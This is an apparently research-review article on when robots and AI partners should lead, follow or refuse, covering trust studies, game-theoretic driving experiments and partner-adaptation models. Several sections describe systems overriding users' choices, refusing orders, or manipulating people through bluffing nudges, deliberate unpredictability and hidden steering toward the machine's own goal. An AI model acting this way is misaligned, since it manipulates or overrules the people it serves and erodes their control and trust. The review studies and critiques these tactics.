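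They also assume that the dog never misjudges a step and that the surroundings don't change. They warn that a faulty AI system could obey a harmful order or leave its user stuck. Unlike a dog, a robot can also say what it sees and let the person decide, so the case for refusing outright is strongest when an explanation would come too late.

### How people judge a robot that refuses

People seem to accept refusals when an order is plainly dangerous. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to read ten short scenarios in which someone gives a robot a risky order. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scenario, participants saw one of three responses, chosen at random: the robot complied, refused and expressed concern that someone could get hurt, or refused and offered a safer alternative,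 such as fetching a dolly. Participants rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

| Response | Average trust |
| --- | --- |
| Complies | 2.84 |
| Refuses with empathy | 6.11 |
| Refuses and offers an alternative | 6.20 |

Participants rated the refusal that offered an alternative as the safest and the empathic refusal as the most empathic. But every order in the study was clearly risky, so the ratings don't show how people react when a robot wrongly refuses a reasonable order. Participants were also reading about someone else's robot and had no work of their own to finish.

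Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to help build a simulated person, and trained agents to decide when to refuse that person's orders. With the kinds of simulated people they had trained on, four types of agent refused about 14 to 17 times per episode, and fewer than 2% of risky orders led to harm. With unfamiliar simulated people and added disturbances, the agents refused 25 to 31 times per episode, but 8% to 11% of risky orders led to harm. Simulated trust fell from over 0.9 to around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

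When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the options of asking for clarification and proposing an alternative, the standard agent became much worse at identifying which orders to refuse. Its score fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on a measure that counts both missed and needless refusals, where 1 is perfect.

### When both partners try to lead

Commitment fails badly if the human is committed too. In the trials by Kataria and colleagues, two cars collided when both had the leader's role. In the work by He and colleagues, the car avoids this by leading only when it is nearly certain that the driver will yield, and by replanning constantly. That is a good safeguard, but it makes the commitment conditional, and people may learn they can make the car back down.

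Experiments with real drivers suggest that they do learn. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested a car that treated each meeting as a new Stackelberg game, with itself as leader, and tried to slow the other driver down. In one study, 45 people chose online whether to yield or pass, and 10 others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. The car got people to yield at first, but over 36 encounters the online group passed it more often and the drivers found ways to avoid being slowed.

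Sagheb and colleagues then built a car that took into account how its behaviour would change the driver's strategy later. In a test with 20 new drivers, it was still crossing the intersection ahead of them after 30 encounters, and it had fewer collisions there than the original car. But the drivers found it harder to predict. In a similar experiment with a drone, the researchers kept people yielding by randomly varying how close a person could come before the drone backed away.

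This undermines the argument that a committed partner is easy to predict. In these studies, the steady leader lost its influence and the erratic one kept it. People also dislike erratic partners. In the merging experiment by Mun and colleagues, the median trust rating was 5 out of 7 for the accommodating car and 2 for a car that used unpredictability to make drivers yield. A car that alternated between the two approaches was rated 3 and was about as effective at making people yield as the unpredictable one.

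Defenders of commitment can reply that these drivers had good reason to resist, because the car gained by slowing them down. The person carrying the table has no such reason, because once they learn that plan A works better, a robot that predictably chooses A is convenient for them.

### When the agent's plan is worse

The robot may also be wrong about which plan is better. Suppose it is 90% sure that plan A is worth 10 and plan B is worth 6, with a 10% chance that the values are reversed. If the person wants B and the robot goes along with it, the pair gets 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 on average. If the robot commits to A, the pair gets an average of 9.6 when the person follows and nothing otherwise. Commitment is therefore better only if the person follows more than two-thirds of the time. If the robot is only 70% sure, the person has to follow more than about 82% of the time. These thresholds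 also depend on the robot's confidence being accurate, and Milli and colleagues showed that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can be confidently wrong.

Mistakes do less harm when the agent commits only to stopping. If a guide dog wrongly refuses to move, the handler loses some time. A robot that wrongly insists on its own route may take someone where they didn't want to go. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes a further safeguard, a chain of command that lets the user override the machine's objection.

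Overriding a refusal makes most sense when the user can judge the reason for it. One of the paper's examples is a robot that won't fetch its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. The owner knows about his drinking, and the disagreement is about how he should live, so he has a strong claim to make the final decision. A blind handler who overrides a robot guide dog, however, can't see the danger it is reacting to.

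### Influence and manipulation

A committed agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the person believes and does. If it doesn't tell the person this, it may be manipulating them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest, rational argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) emphasizes deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, and counts deliberately causing false beliefs as a special case.

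*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) shows that a machine can steer people toward its own goal even when they can't see its actions. Participants used a mouse or touchscreen to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on both their action and the machine's hidden action. In one experiment with 20 people, the machine responded with a fixed multiple of the person's action, then tested slightly different multiples and adjusted toward the one that served its goal better. Over repeated rounds, participants moved to the point that was best for the machine, at their own expense, even though they kept responding sensibly to what they saw. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that such algorithms may need limits when a machine's goals conflict with people's.

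A car edging forward at a crossing is less troubling, since the driver can see it move. But the persuasive car would still brake if its safety limit required it, so it is bluffing if it moves in a way that makes drivers think it won't stop.

One reply is to make the influence public. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, propose that a car should commit in advance to a known rule for when it nudges forward. Suppose the car intends to go 30% of the time, and a driver will wait only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that it intends to go. Without a signal, the driver goes. If the car nudges only when it intends to go, a driver who fully trusts the signal will wait every time they see it. A driver who gives the signal a weight of θ and their earlier belief a weight of 1 − θ will put the chance at 0.3 + 0.7θ after a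 nudge, so they will wait only if θ is at least 2/7, and below that no signal can change what they do.

An AI can exploit people even when its signalling rule is public. The car could nudge every time it intends to go, and also on three out of every seven occasions when it intends to stop. A nudge would then mean a 50% chance that the car is going, so a fully trusting driver would still wait. The driver would therefore wait 60% of the time for a car that goes 30% of the time. Peng and colleagues call their approach transparent, and a driver who knew the rule would hold no false belief. But real drivers are unlikely to study a car's signalling rule, and the tests were simulations.

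Openness may also be the wrong test. According to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), defining manipulation as hidden influence misses important cases and encourages people to hold victims responsible for spotting it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses a test proposed by Pettigrew, in which influence passes if the person would consider it beneficial both before and after it happens. Asking only afterwards isn't enough, because the influence may have changed what the person wants. The robot that insists on plan A would probably pass, since someone who knew about its sensor would want A from the start. The car that Sagheb and colleagues built to slow other drivers would probably fail.

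## The case for switching roles according to the partner

On the third view, the agent should lead if its partner is willing to follow, and follow if not. It rarely knows in advance whether a partner is willing, so it has to find out during the task.

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) bases the robot's role on what the robot knows. Factory mechanics often have their own preferred way to do an assembly job, and a robot with nothing to add should learn that preference and assist. A robot that has information the person lacks can do more as an equal partner, which sometimes means steering the person away from their first choice. People vary widely in how they respond to being steered, so the robot also needs a partner model, a representation of how this person chooses and changes actions.

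### The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues introduced the best-known partner model of this kind in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*. Its basic unit is the mode, a complete way of doing the task together that specifies what each partner does in every situation. The table task has two modes, turning the table one way towards plan A and the other way towards plan B. At each step the person acts on one mode and sees the robot acting on one. If the two differ, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α and otherwise keeps their own:

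$$P(\text{next mode} = m_R) = \alpha, \qquad P(\text{next mode} = m_H) = 1 - \alpha$$

Here *m*_R is the robot's mode, *m*_H is the person's mode, and α is the person's adaptability. Someone with α = 0 never switches, and someone with α = 1 switches after a single disagreement. The model also assigns a small probability to actions that fit neither mode, and these don't change the robot's estimate of α.

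In the model, the person has a "bounded memory" and judges what the robot is doing by the mode it followed most often in the last *k* steps. This assumption draws on Herbert Simon's idea that people seldom have the time or mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions. Limiting the memory also keeps the calculation manageable, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with *k*.

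A robot with too short a memory can misjudge its partner. In their pilot study of 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues used a robot that looked back only one step (*k* = 1), and some participants and the robot kept swapping plans at the same moment. Suppose the robot gives way and turns towards B just as the person gives way and turns towards A. If the person then goes back to B, the robot sees them adopting the plan it has just followed, concludes that they are adaptable and starts pushing for A again. But the person has only returned to their original plan. Some participants were very unhappy with this robot. With *k* = 3 the robot could tell the difference, and the researchers used that value in the main study.

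The robot can't directly observe α, the person's adaptability, but it can observe other relevant facts, such as the angle of the table. It therefore treats the task as a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a type of partially observable Markov decision process. The robot keeps a probability for each possible value of α, updates these probabilities after each of the person's moves, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward over the whole task, giving later rewards less weight.

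If both partners turn the table the same way, the robot learns nothing about whether the person would have switched. It can find out only by disagreeing, which takes time. The planning method weighs the lost time against the value of the information. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that, in a task with several stages, this might lead the robot to oppose a person who is already doing the right thing, because disagreeing takes little time at that stage and knowing the person's adaptability will be useful later.

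### When to stop pushing

In the table game, A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.88, and the person starts out turning towards B. The robot at first gives equal probability to adaptabilities (α) of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each time the person persists with B, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, the chance that a person with that adaptability would have persisted, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

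| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Mean α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.5 |
| After one refusal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| After two refusals | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.167 |

Pushing once more, then complying if that fails, has an expected value of 0.88 × (10*m* + 6(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the mean adaptability. This is 7.04 at the start, 6.16 after one refusal and 5.87 after two. Complying at once is worth 6, so the robot pushes twice and complies after the second refusal.

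In general, with a discount factor γ, one more push is worthwhile if

$$m > \frac{(1-\gamma)\,B}{\gamma\,(A-B)}$$

With these numbers, the threshold is about 20%. If B were worth 9, the delay wouldn't be worthwhile even with a person who was certain to switch, and the robot would follow from the start. If B were worth only 2, the threshold would drop to about 3% and the robot would hold out until the seventh refusal.

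This calculation covers only the next push, whereas the full method plans over the whole task, in which turning the table takes many steps and people may switch back. Allowing for later pushes raises the value of the first push from 7.04 to 7.11, but in this small example it doesn't change the point at which the robot gives way.

The table uses the same numbers to compare the expected reward under the three positions: a robot that always follows, one that never gives way, and one that pushes up to twice before complying.

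| Person's adaptability | Always follows | Always commits | Switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 4.65 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6.47 | 6.27 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 8.46 | 8.34 |
| 1 | 6 | 8.80 | 8.80 |
| **Average** | **6** | **6.32** | **7.11** |

For any one kind of person, the better of the two fixed roles does at least as well as switching. If the robot had full information about its partner's adaptability, it would follow a person who never adapts and commit with everyone else. Switching has the best average because the robot lacks this information, and switching reduces the loss from a wrong guess. This advantage depends on the mix of people. If more than about two-thirds had an adaptability of 0, and the rest were spread evenly over the other values, the robot would do best to follow from the start.

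### Carrying the table

For the main test of the model, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited people online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analysed 69 responses. Participants first said which way they would like to turn the table. To make B attractive, the researchers told them that the table was already angled slightly towards it, and excluded anyone who still chose A. Participants then clicked a button to turn the table. If the robot, called HERB, turned the same way, they saw a video of the table moving. Otherwise the table stayed still and they saw a message that they and the robot had disagreed.

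Each participant worked with one of three robots. The fixed robot always turned towards A. The mutually adaptive robot used the model. The third went through cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles for a round so that the robot can learn the person's preferences from how they perform its role.

With the mutually adaptive robot, 57% of people ended up carrying out plan A, compared with 26% with the cross-trained robot (p = 0.036, meaning that a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two robots had the same effect). Cross-training aims to learn the person's preference, so its lower figure is unsurprising. Everyone who worked with the fixed robot eventually adopted A, because the table wouldn't move otherwise.

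Participants trusted the mutually adaptive robot more than the fixed one, agreeing more strongly with the statement "HERB is trustworthy" after working with it (p = 0.048). This evidence is thin, since it rests on a single statement, and responses to two others, about satisfaction and collaboration, showed no significant difference. The written comments also favoured the adaptive robot. A fifth of the people who worked with the fixed robot wrote negative remarks about its behaviour, while about a quarter of those who worked with the adaptive robot wrote that it had tried to anticipate or understand them. The adaptive robot's ratings for trustworthiness, for its actions and for collaboration were also no more than half a point worse than the cross-trained robot's on the five-point scale.

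### What people learn from a robot that gives way

If giving way builds trust, and trust makes people more willing to adapt, a robot could follow stubborn people at first and lead them later. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this with 43 people who did the table task four times. After the second round, the robot reset its estimate of each person and tried again to steer them towards A.

Trust rose among the people who hadn't adapted (p < 0.001), but they didn't become noticeably more willing to follow. Overall, 47% of participants followed the robot's plan in the first half and 53% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.518). Everyone who had adapted stayed with A, and only 13% of the others switched to it. The people who hadn't adapted had also become more confident that they could complete the task. Their own way had worked, so they had little reason to try another.

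The people who adapted in the first half tended to trust the robot more at the outset and have less confidence in themselves. A robot that leads people who are willing to follow will therefore mostly lead people who are unsure of their own judgment. This helps them if the robot is right but misleads them if it is wrong.

A second follow-up tested whether adaptability carries over to a different task, in which a person and a robot meet in a corridor and must pass on opposite sides. When 65 people did only this task, 48% of them changed sides for the robot. Another 58 people did the table task first and the corridor task afterwards. Of those who had refused to adapt in the table task, 79% refused again in the corridor, but only half of those who had adapted with the table adapted again. Adaptability in the first task predicted adaptability in the second (p = 0.028), but explained only about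 12% of the variation.

The participants' explanations suggest that many were responding to what they had seen the robot do. "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground," one wrote. Among those who adapted to the robot in the table task but not in the corridor task, 29% said they were on the correct side because people should walk on the right. Nikolaidis and colleagues suspect that people become less adaptable as they come to expect the robot to adapt, but left this for later work.

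If they are right, the model has a problem because it treats a person's adaptability as fixed for the length of a task, when it may depend partly on what the robot has done before. A robot that follows everyone who resists gives people a reason to resist, just as drivers learned to block the merging car that predictably gave way. Giving way does less harm in the table task, where the worst result is that the pair settles for 6 instead of 10.

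### A robot that could simply ignore its user

In the table task, a robot that has to finish the job must eventually give way if the person won't. In shared autonomy, by contrast, a person steers a robot with a joystick and the robot assists or corrects the steering. Only the robot's movements affect the task, and the robot can ignore the joystick. A planner that optimized only for task success would always ignore it.

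*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by adding a penalty for disagreement to the robot's reward. In the task, a robot arm had to pick up one of two bottles, which the planner valued at 11 and 10 points. Each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32 points, so four steps outweighed the extra point for the better bottle. The robot keeps moving toward that bottle if it predicts that the person will switch soon, and complies if it predicts a long disagreement.

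The robot also has to infer the person's goal from noisy joystick movements, and the same movement can lead towards either bottle. It therefore keeps probabilities for two hidden variables, the person's goal and their adaptability. The person is uncertain about the robot's goal too, so the planner scales the penalty by the probability that the person would think the robot was heading for the other bottle. Moving straight ahead between the two bottles incurs little penalty because it commits the robot to neither. The robot tends to start this way and observe whether the person adjusts the joystick.

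In the experiment, 51 people each did the task three times with a real robot arm. Each chose a bottle, and the researchers then defined the other one as better. One group worked with an arm that followed their preference, one with an arm that always went to its own goal, and one with an arm that used the model.

| Robot arm | People who ended at the robot's bottle at least once | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
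| Follows the person | 2 of 17 | Not significantly different from the switching arm |
| Switches | 12 of 16 | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Always goes to its own goal | All | Lower than for the switching arm (p = 0.010) |

The switching arm thus kept people's trust while persuading most of them, and people who worked with it rated the collaboration more highly than people who worked with the fixed arm. But each group had only 16 or 17 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in trust between the switching and following arms.

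The researchers also told the groups with the following and switching arms that the robot had a mind of its own and might not obey their inputs. They don't report warning the group with the fixed arm. Some of that arm's lower ratings may therefore reflect participants' surprise at being overruled.

Simulations by Nikolaidis and colleagues showed another problem. Some simulated users who would never adapt began by moving the joystick straight ahead. By the time the robot inferred that they wouldn't adapt, it was already close to its own bottle, so it took that bottle anyway. If a real person couldn't see what the robot was waiting for, the delay would in effect overrule their choice.

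### How good the robot's plan really was

In these studies, the robot's plan was better because the researchers defined it that way. Only in the table task did they have a reason, which was that the robot could see the door. In the corridor task, they set the robot's goal to conflict with whichever side the person preferred. In the bottle task, they measured the team's performance by the points they had assigned to the bottle, so an arm that always imposed its plan scored the maximum by definition. The experiments measure how far people will go along with a robot and what they think of it afterwards, but not whether pairs do better work when the robot's judgment can be wrong.

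Excluding people who already preferred the robot's plan made the disagreements possible, but it means the 57% is a share only of those who started out disagreeing with the robot. It doesn't measure how the robot would have treated someone whose plan was right from the start.

If the robot is only 90% sure that plan A is better, the expected values are 9.6 and 6.4, as before. With the earlier discount and beliefs about adaptability, the robot gives way after one refusal instead of two. If it is only 70% sure, it follows from the start.

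A harder problem is that the model counts every refusal as evidence about the person and never as evidence about the plan. Suppose the person carrying the table has noticed a step on the side where plan A would take them, and holds out for B. The robot records low adaptability. It eventually gives way, but for the wrong reason, and it will push for A again with the next person. In the work by Milli and colleagues, the robot treats an order as information about what is best, and a defender of following could say that a refusal should count in the same way. A robot could treat a refusal as evidence about both the person and the plan, by comparing how likely it would be from a stubborn person with a bad plan and from a reasonable person with a good one. One refusal usually won't show which explanation is right, which is a reason to ask the person why.

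The designers also have to supply the modes in advance, with a measure of how good each one is. If the person wants to tip the table on its side and slide it through the door, the table-carrying robot has no mode for that and can only treat the action as random. Cross-training requires less to be specified in advance, and Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. They also expect the model to fail where people reason about a long history or about each other's beliefs, as in poker.

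### Later models

The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model assumes that people adapt by copying the robot's mode. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, start from the observation that people often change only part of what they do. In their experiment, 60 people cleared a table with a robot three times. The person could put two cups in a bin, move the bins and empty a heavy bottle of water. People didn't know that the robot might knock a bin off the table, or that it couldn't lift the far bottle while it was full. The cells show how many objects the pair clears in one round:

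| | Person clears the cups | Also moves the bin | Also empties the bottle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Robot does nothing** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Robot picks up the near bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Robot picks up both bottles** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot moves first and the person makes what they believe is the best response, much as in a Stackelberg game. After seeing the result, the person has an assumed 90% probability of learning the true payoffs, but only for the action the robot has just tried. Someone who has watched the robot knock over the bin will move the bin next time but still has no reason to empty the bottle. The robot's best plan is therefore to attempt both bottles in the first round, even though it will fail and score 0. Its expected total over all three rounds is about 7.6 objects. A robot designed for people who learn everything from one demonstration starts with the near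 bottle instead, and its expected total is 4.6 under the same assumptions.

In the experiment, the robot that failed on purpose earned 42% more than the other robot when it couldn't check what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them and told the robot. People learned somewhat more slowly than in the model. In the second round, 73% emptied the bottle, compared with 90% in the model, though everyone did by the third. Nikolaidis and colleagues still assume that the robot knows the true payoffs. A robot that could talk might simply have asked people to empty the bottle. In the same group's later study, *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), spoken commands got every participant to adopt the better plan.

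The earlier model assumes that a person's willingness to adapt stays constant, so a given person is as likely to give way on the robot's tenth push as on its first. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025) drop this assumption in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*. In their model, a person and a robot carry an object through gaps between obstacles. The robot leads at first, but a measure of the person's stubbornness grows exponentially as the route departs from what they probably prefer. As it grows, the robot gives more weight to the person's likely preferences in choosing a route. Once the measure passes a threshold, the robot follows for the rest of the task.

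To estimate how long people will follow a robot before losing patience, Mahmud and colleagues showed 20 people videos of a robot leading and asked when they would stop following it. They then simulated the task. In one layout, the more patient simulated people took over at step 42 or step 66, but by then the robot's gap was the more attractive one from where they stood, so they still went through it. On a combined measure of distance and risk, the route scored 22% lower on average than when the person led throughout. However, that measure was the robot's own, and Mahmud and colleagues didn't compare the results with a robot that always led. It also isn't clear that the simulated people had been persuaded of anything, since the robot had already led them far enough that turning back no longer made sense.

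Sagheb and colleagues model how a person's strategy changes over many encounters with a robot. One hidden variable represents the person's current strategy, and a second represents the rule by which that strategy changes. This rule can itself shift in response to the robot. In simulations, a robot that tracked only the current strategy had to start learning again whenever the simulated people changed their habits, and it influenced them less often.

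Researchers have also found ways to avoid listing the modes by hand. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains an agent to discover the strategies that partners use and to work out which one a new partner is following. In its study with 119 participants, this agent earned higher team scores than two alternatives. Nested training, as in *NestRL* (2026), can produce agents that test an unfamiliar partner before committing, without a hand-built model of adaptability.

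An agent can also decide explicitly who should adapt. In *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the agent changes its own behaviour when it judges that it should adapt, and instructs the person only when it judges that they should. In an evaluation with 32 volunteers, people found its suggestions reasonable in nearly 75% of scenarios, but they disagreed with one another about which partner should adapt in the same situation.

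## Whether people want a partner that leads

An agent can lead only people who are willing to work with it. In the table-carrying study, people trusted the robot that switched roles more than the one that never gave way, but each person met only one robot, so nobody compared the two directly. In other experiments, people chose between partners, adjusted a partner's behaviour or picked their own role on every turn. The researchers also recorded scores, so it is possible to check whether people prefer the partners they do best with.

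### Choosing between partners

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a computer game with two of five AI partners. Targets worth up to 15 points drift across a circular area, and each player clicks on a target to send an avatar to intercept it. Only one player can collect each target, and both can see which one the other is after. They aim for a high combined score. Participants played a three-minute round with each partner with at most 5 targets in the area at once, then rated both partners and chose the one they preferred. They did the same with up to 15 targets.

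All five agents used the same planner, which searches for the most valuable sequence of up to three targets. They differed in how much they took the person into account. The percentages show how often people preferred each agent to the other agent they had played with.

| Agent | Behaviour | Preferred, few targets | Preferred, many targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorant | Ignores what the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
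| Omit | Leaves the targets the person is about to collect | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays out of the person's half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but also pauses between targets for as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

With few targets, teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent and almost as high with Omit. With many, they scored slightly higher with Omit, but the difference could be due to chance. The Ignorant agent collected more points than any other agent, and its human partners collected the fewest. People could see that it was good at the game, and with few targets they rated it as competent as Divide and Delay, but they still didn't want to play with it. Of those who had played with both Ignorant and Omit, 82% chose Omit with few targets and 71% with many,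 although each figure comes from only about 29 people.

To find out what people were responding to, Mayer and colleagues gave each agent a utility based on features such as its score, and modelled people's choices as noisily rational, as in the work on obedience. The gap between the person's score and the agent's had a clear effect on the choice, but neither score did by itself. People preferred agents that scored about as much as they did, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, they also avoided agents that took targets they had already clicked on.

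Together, these objective measures predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Ratings of statements such as "The bot and I were a team" predicted more than 80% of choices. However, people gave these ratings just before they chose, so the ratings may reflect the same preference rather than explain it.

The Ignorant agent does best on points when targets are scarce, but people choose Bottom-Feeder most often. Omit does nearly as well on both measures, which supports following when giving way loses few points. An agent that gives up one target can go after another. The partners carrying the table can't divide the work like this, so giving way there loses 4 of the 10 points. The game also gave the considerate agents the target the person had clicked on, which a robot usually has to infer.

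Defenders of commitment could also object that the Ignorant agent wasn't really leading. It had no joint plan for the person to join, and it took points the person wanted. Like the other agents, it also changed course when a new route promised at least 20% more points. In pilot tests, people found agents with a lower threshold erratic and agents with a higher one too rigid.

### Seeing the plan and setting it

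People might dislike a committed partner because they can't tell what it will do, or because they had no say in what it does. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) compared the effects of seeing and setting an agent's behaviour. They used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and deliver it. Both players earn a point for each delivery.

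The AI chef learned to play through Behavior Shaping, a version of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Behavior Shaping adds bonuses or penalties for particular behaviours and shows the agent how large they are:

$$r'_t = R(s_t, a_t) + \sum_k \psi_k(s_t, a_t \mid \omega_k)$$

Here *R* is the game's ordinary reward for the players' actions *a* in situation *s* at step *t*, and ψ_*k* adds ω_*k* to the agent's reward each time it performs behaviour *k*. The three behaviours were putting an onion in the pot, putting soup in a dish and delivering it. If the weight ω for delivering is −1, the agent gets 1 − 1 = 0 when it delivers a dish itself and 1 when its partner does, so it learns to leave deliveries to its partner. If the weight is +1, it gets 2 when it delivers a dish itself and still gets 1 when its partner does, so it learns to deliver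 when it can.

The training program picks random weights for each game, so a single agent learns many styles of play and practises with varied partners. After training, a person can choose a style by setting the weights.

In the first experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez hid the Behavior Shaping agent's controls and set all its weights to 0. They had 59 people play 45-second rounds with this agent and with one trained by ordinary self-play, which had practised with copies of itself. Teams delivered more dishes with the Behavior Shaping agent in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four. In the fifth, one chef does all the cooking and delivering while the other passes supplies, so varying the weights in training did little to vary how the chefs worked together.

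In the second experiment, 116 participants played with three versions of the Behavior Shaping agent. Before each round with the controllable version, participants could encourage, discourage or leave neutral two kinds of work: handling onions, and plating and delivering dishes. The fixed version had random settings that participants could see but not change, and the hidden version had random settings that they couldn't see. In each of two kitchens, participants played three rounds with each version and then chose one for a tenth round. They earned a bonus for every dish.

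After each round, participants rated their partner on a scale with 21 steps. The table shows how far the average ratings were above those of the hidden version, after adjusting for the score:

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, visible settings | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Controllable settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

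Delivering one more dish raised the ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment by about 1.2 points, slightly less than being able to set the partner's behaviour did.

Seeing the settings accounted for most of the gain in predictability, but it didn't make the partner noticeably more enjoyable. This complicates the commitment view, because an agent that announces its plan and keeps to it may be easy to work around but no more likable than one whose plan is hidden. Control also made people more demanding. They rated a partner lower when it seemed to depart from its settings, and their ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment dropped more when they had chosen the settings themselves.

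For the tenth round, most people chose the controllable version. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one kind of work and discourage the other, even though different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will accept a lower score for a partner with one predictable job. But people had only three rounds in each kitchen to try the controls, so they may not have found the best settings.

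The experiment supports letting the person decide how to divide the work. It provides less evidence about whether people would accept a leader with better information, because the agent had no private knowledge that would have made its choice of settings better than the person's.

### Wanting to lead, and when people stop wanting to

In a third study, *Human Leading or Following Preferences*, Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2024) asked people directly whether they wanted to lead. They had 48 people, nearly all students, work with a mobile robot called Fetch to arrange 20 coloured blocks in a pattern. Participants had 45 seconds to memorise the pattern, then received a version in which some positions showed two possible colours, one of them wrong. The robot knew the right colours but was slower at moving blocks. Each partner could choose its own next block or assign one to the other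 through a tablet.

*Adapting to Human Preferences to Lead or Follow in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that adjusts a robot's role to both the person's preference and their performance. At each decision, the planner estimates from the person's actions how much they want to lead and how well they are doing. It then divides the next tasks between the partners to keep the expected cost low, and schedules the tasks to finish as early as possible.

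The robot leads by default. It lets the person lead if they want to and perform acceptably, and takes the lead back if they make too many errors or plan inefficiently. In a trial, an experimenter played several kinds of partner, including one who led well at first, then forgot the pattern but still wanted to lead.

In interviews after the main study, 17 of the 48 participants said they had wanted to lead and 20 had leaned towards leading. Only 4 had leaned towards following and 3 had wanted to follow, while the other 4 fitted none of these groups. On the hardest pattern, however, people chose fewer blocks for themselves and did more of the ones the robot assigned. People who generally wanted to lead were thus willing to follow when the robot's memory was more useful to them.

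That second result needs caution because the robot also took over when people made mistakes. Participants could refuse an assignment only by accepting it on the tablet and then returning it, which Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues deliberately made less convenient than the robot's way of refusing. Some of the extra following may therefore have been the robot's decision. People can also want to do more of the work without wanting control. Participants said they handled more blocks because the robot was slow, and some would have given it more if the task had been longer or more tiring.

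Trust in the robot rose over the three shared tasks, and people reported less mental effort and frustration than when they worked alone. But everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Everyone also worked with the same adaptive robot, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred it to one that always led or always followed. In an earlier study that compared strategies using a simulated robot, Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues reported that balancing the person's preferences against the team's goals kept performance high without making people think worse of the robot.

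People say they want control in other settings too. In a negotiation game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants could say which kind of AI help they would want if they played again. Significantly more of them picked an advisor (107, or 44%) than a delegate that would act for them.

People's stated preferences don't always match how they respond to a working system. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues cite a study of household robots in which people said they preferred robots with less autonomy, but leaned towards the autonomous robot when the job was carrying biscuits from the kitchen.

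### Changing roles from turn to turn

Chess players who could choose their role on every move led only about half the time. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, used hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner (the "brain") names a type of piece and the other (the "hand") decides where to move it. The brain leads in that it settles part of the plan first and the hand has to work within that choice. The 21 participants came from a local chess club and ranged from novices to strong club players. Their partner was Maia, a chess program trained to play like a human, set to the level of an intermediate club player.

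Before playing, 13 of the 21 participants said they would rather be the brain with a weaker or equal partner, and 14 said they would rather be the hand with a stronger one. During the games, participants chose to be the brain on 558 of 1,167 moves and switched roles on 405, about a third.

In interviews, players said they took the hand role when they had too many options or too little time, because the AI's choice of piece left them fewer moves to consider. They took the brain role when they no longer trusted the AI. One did so to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Others chose a role to test the AI on an easy move before relying on it, much as the table-carrying robot disagrees with a person to find out how adaptable that person is.

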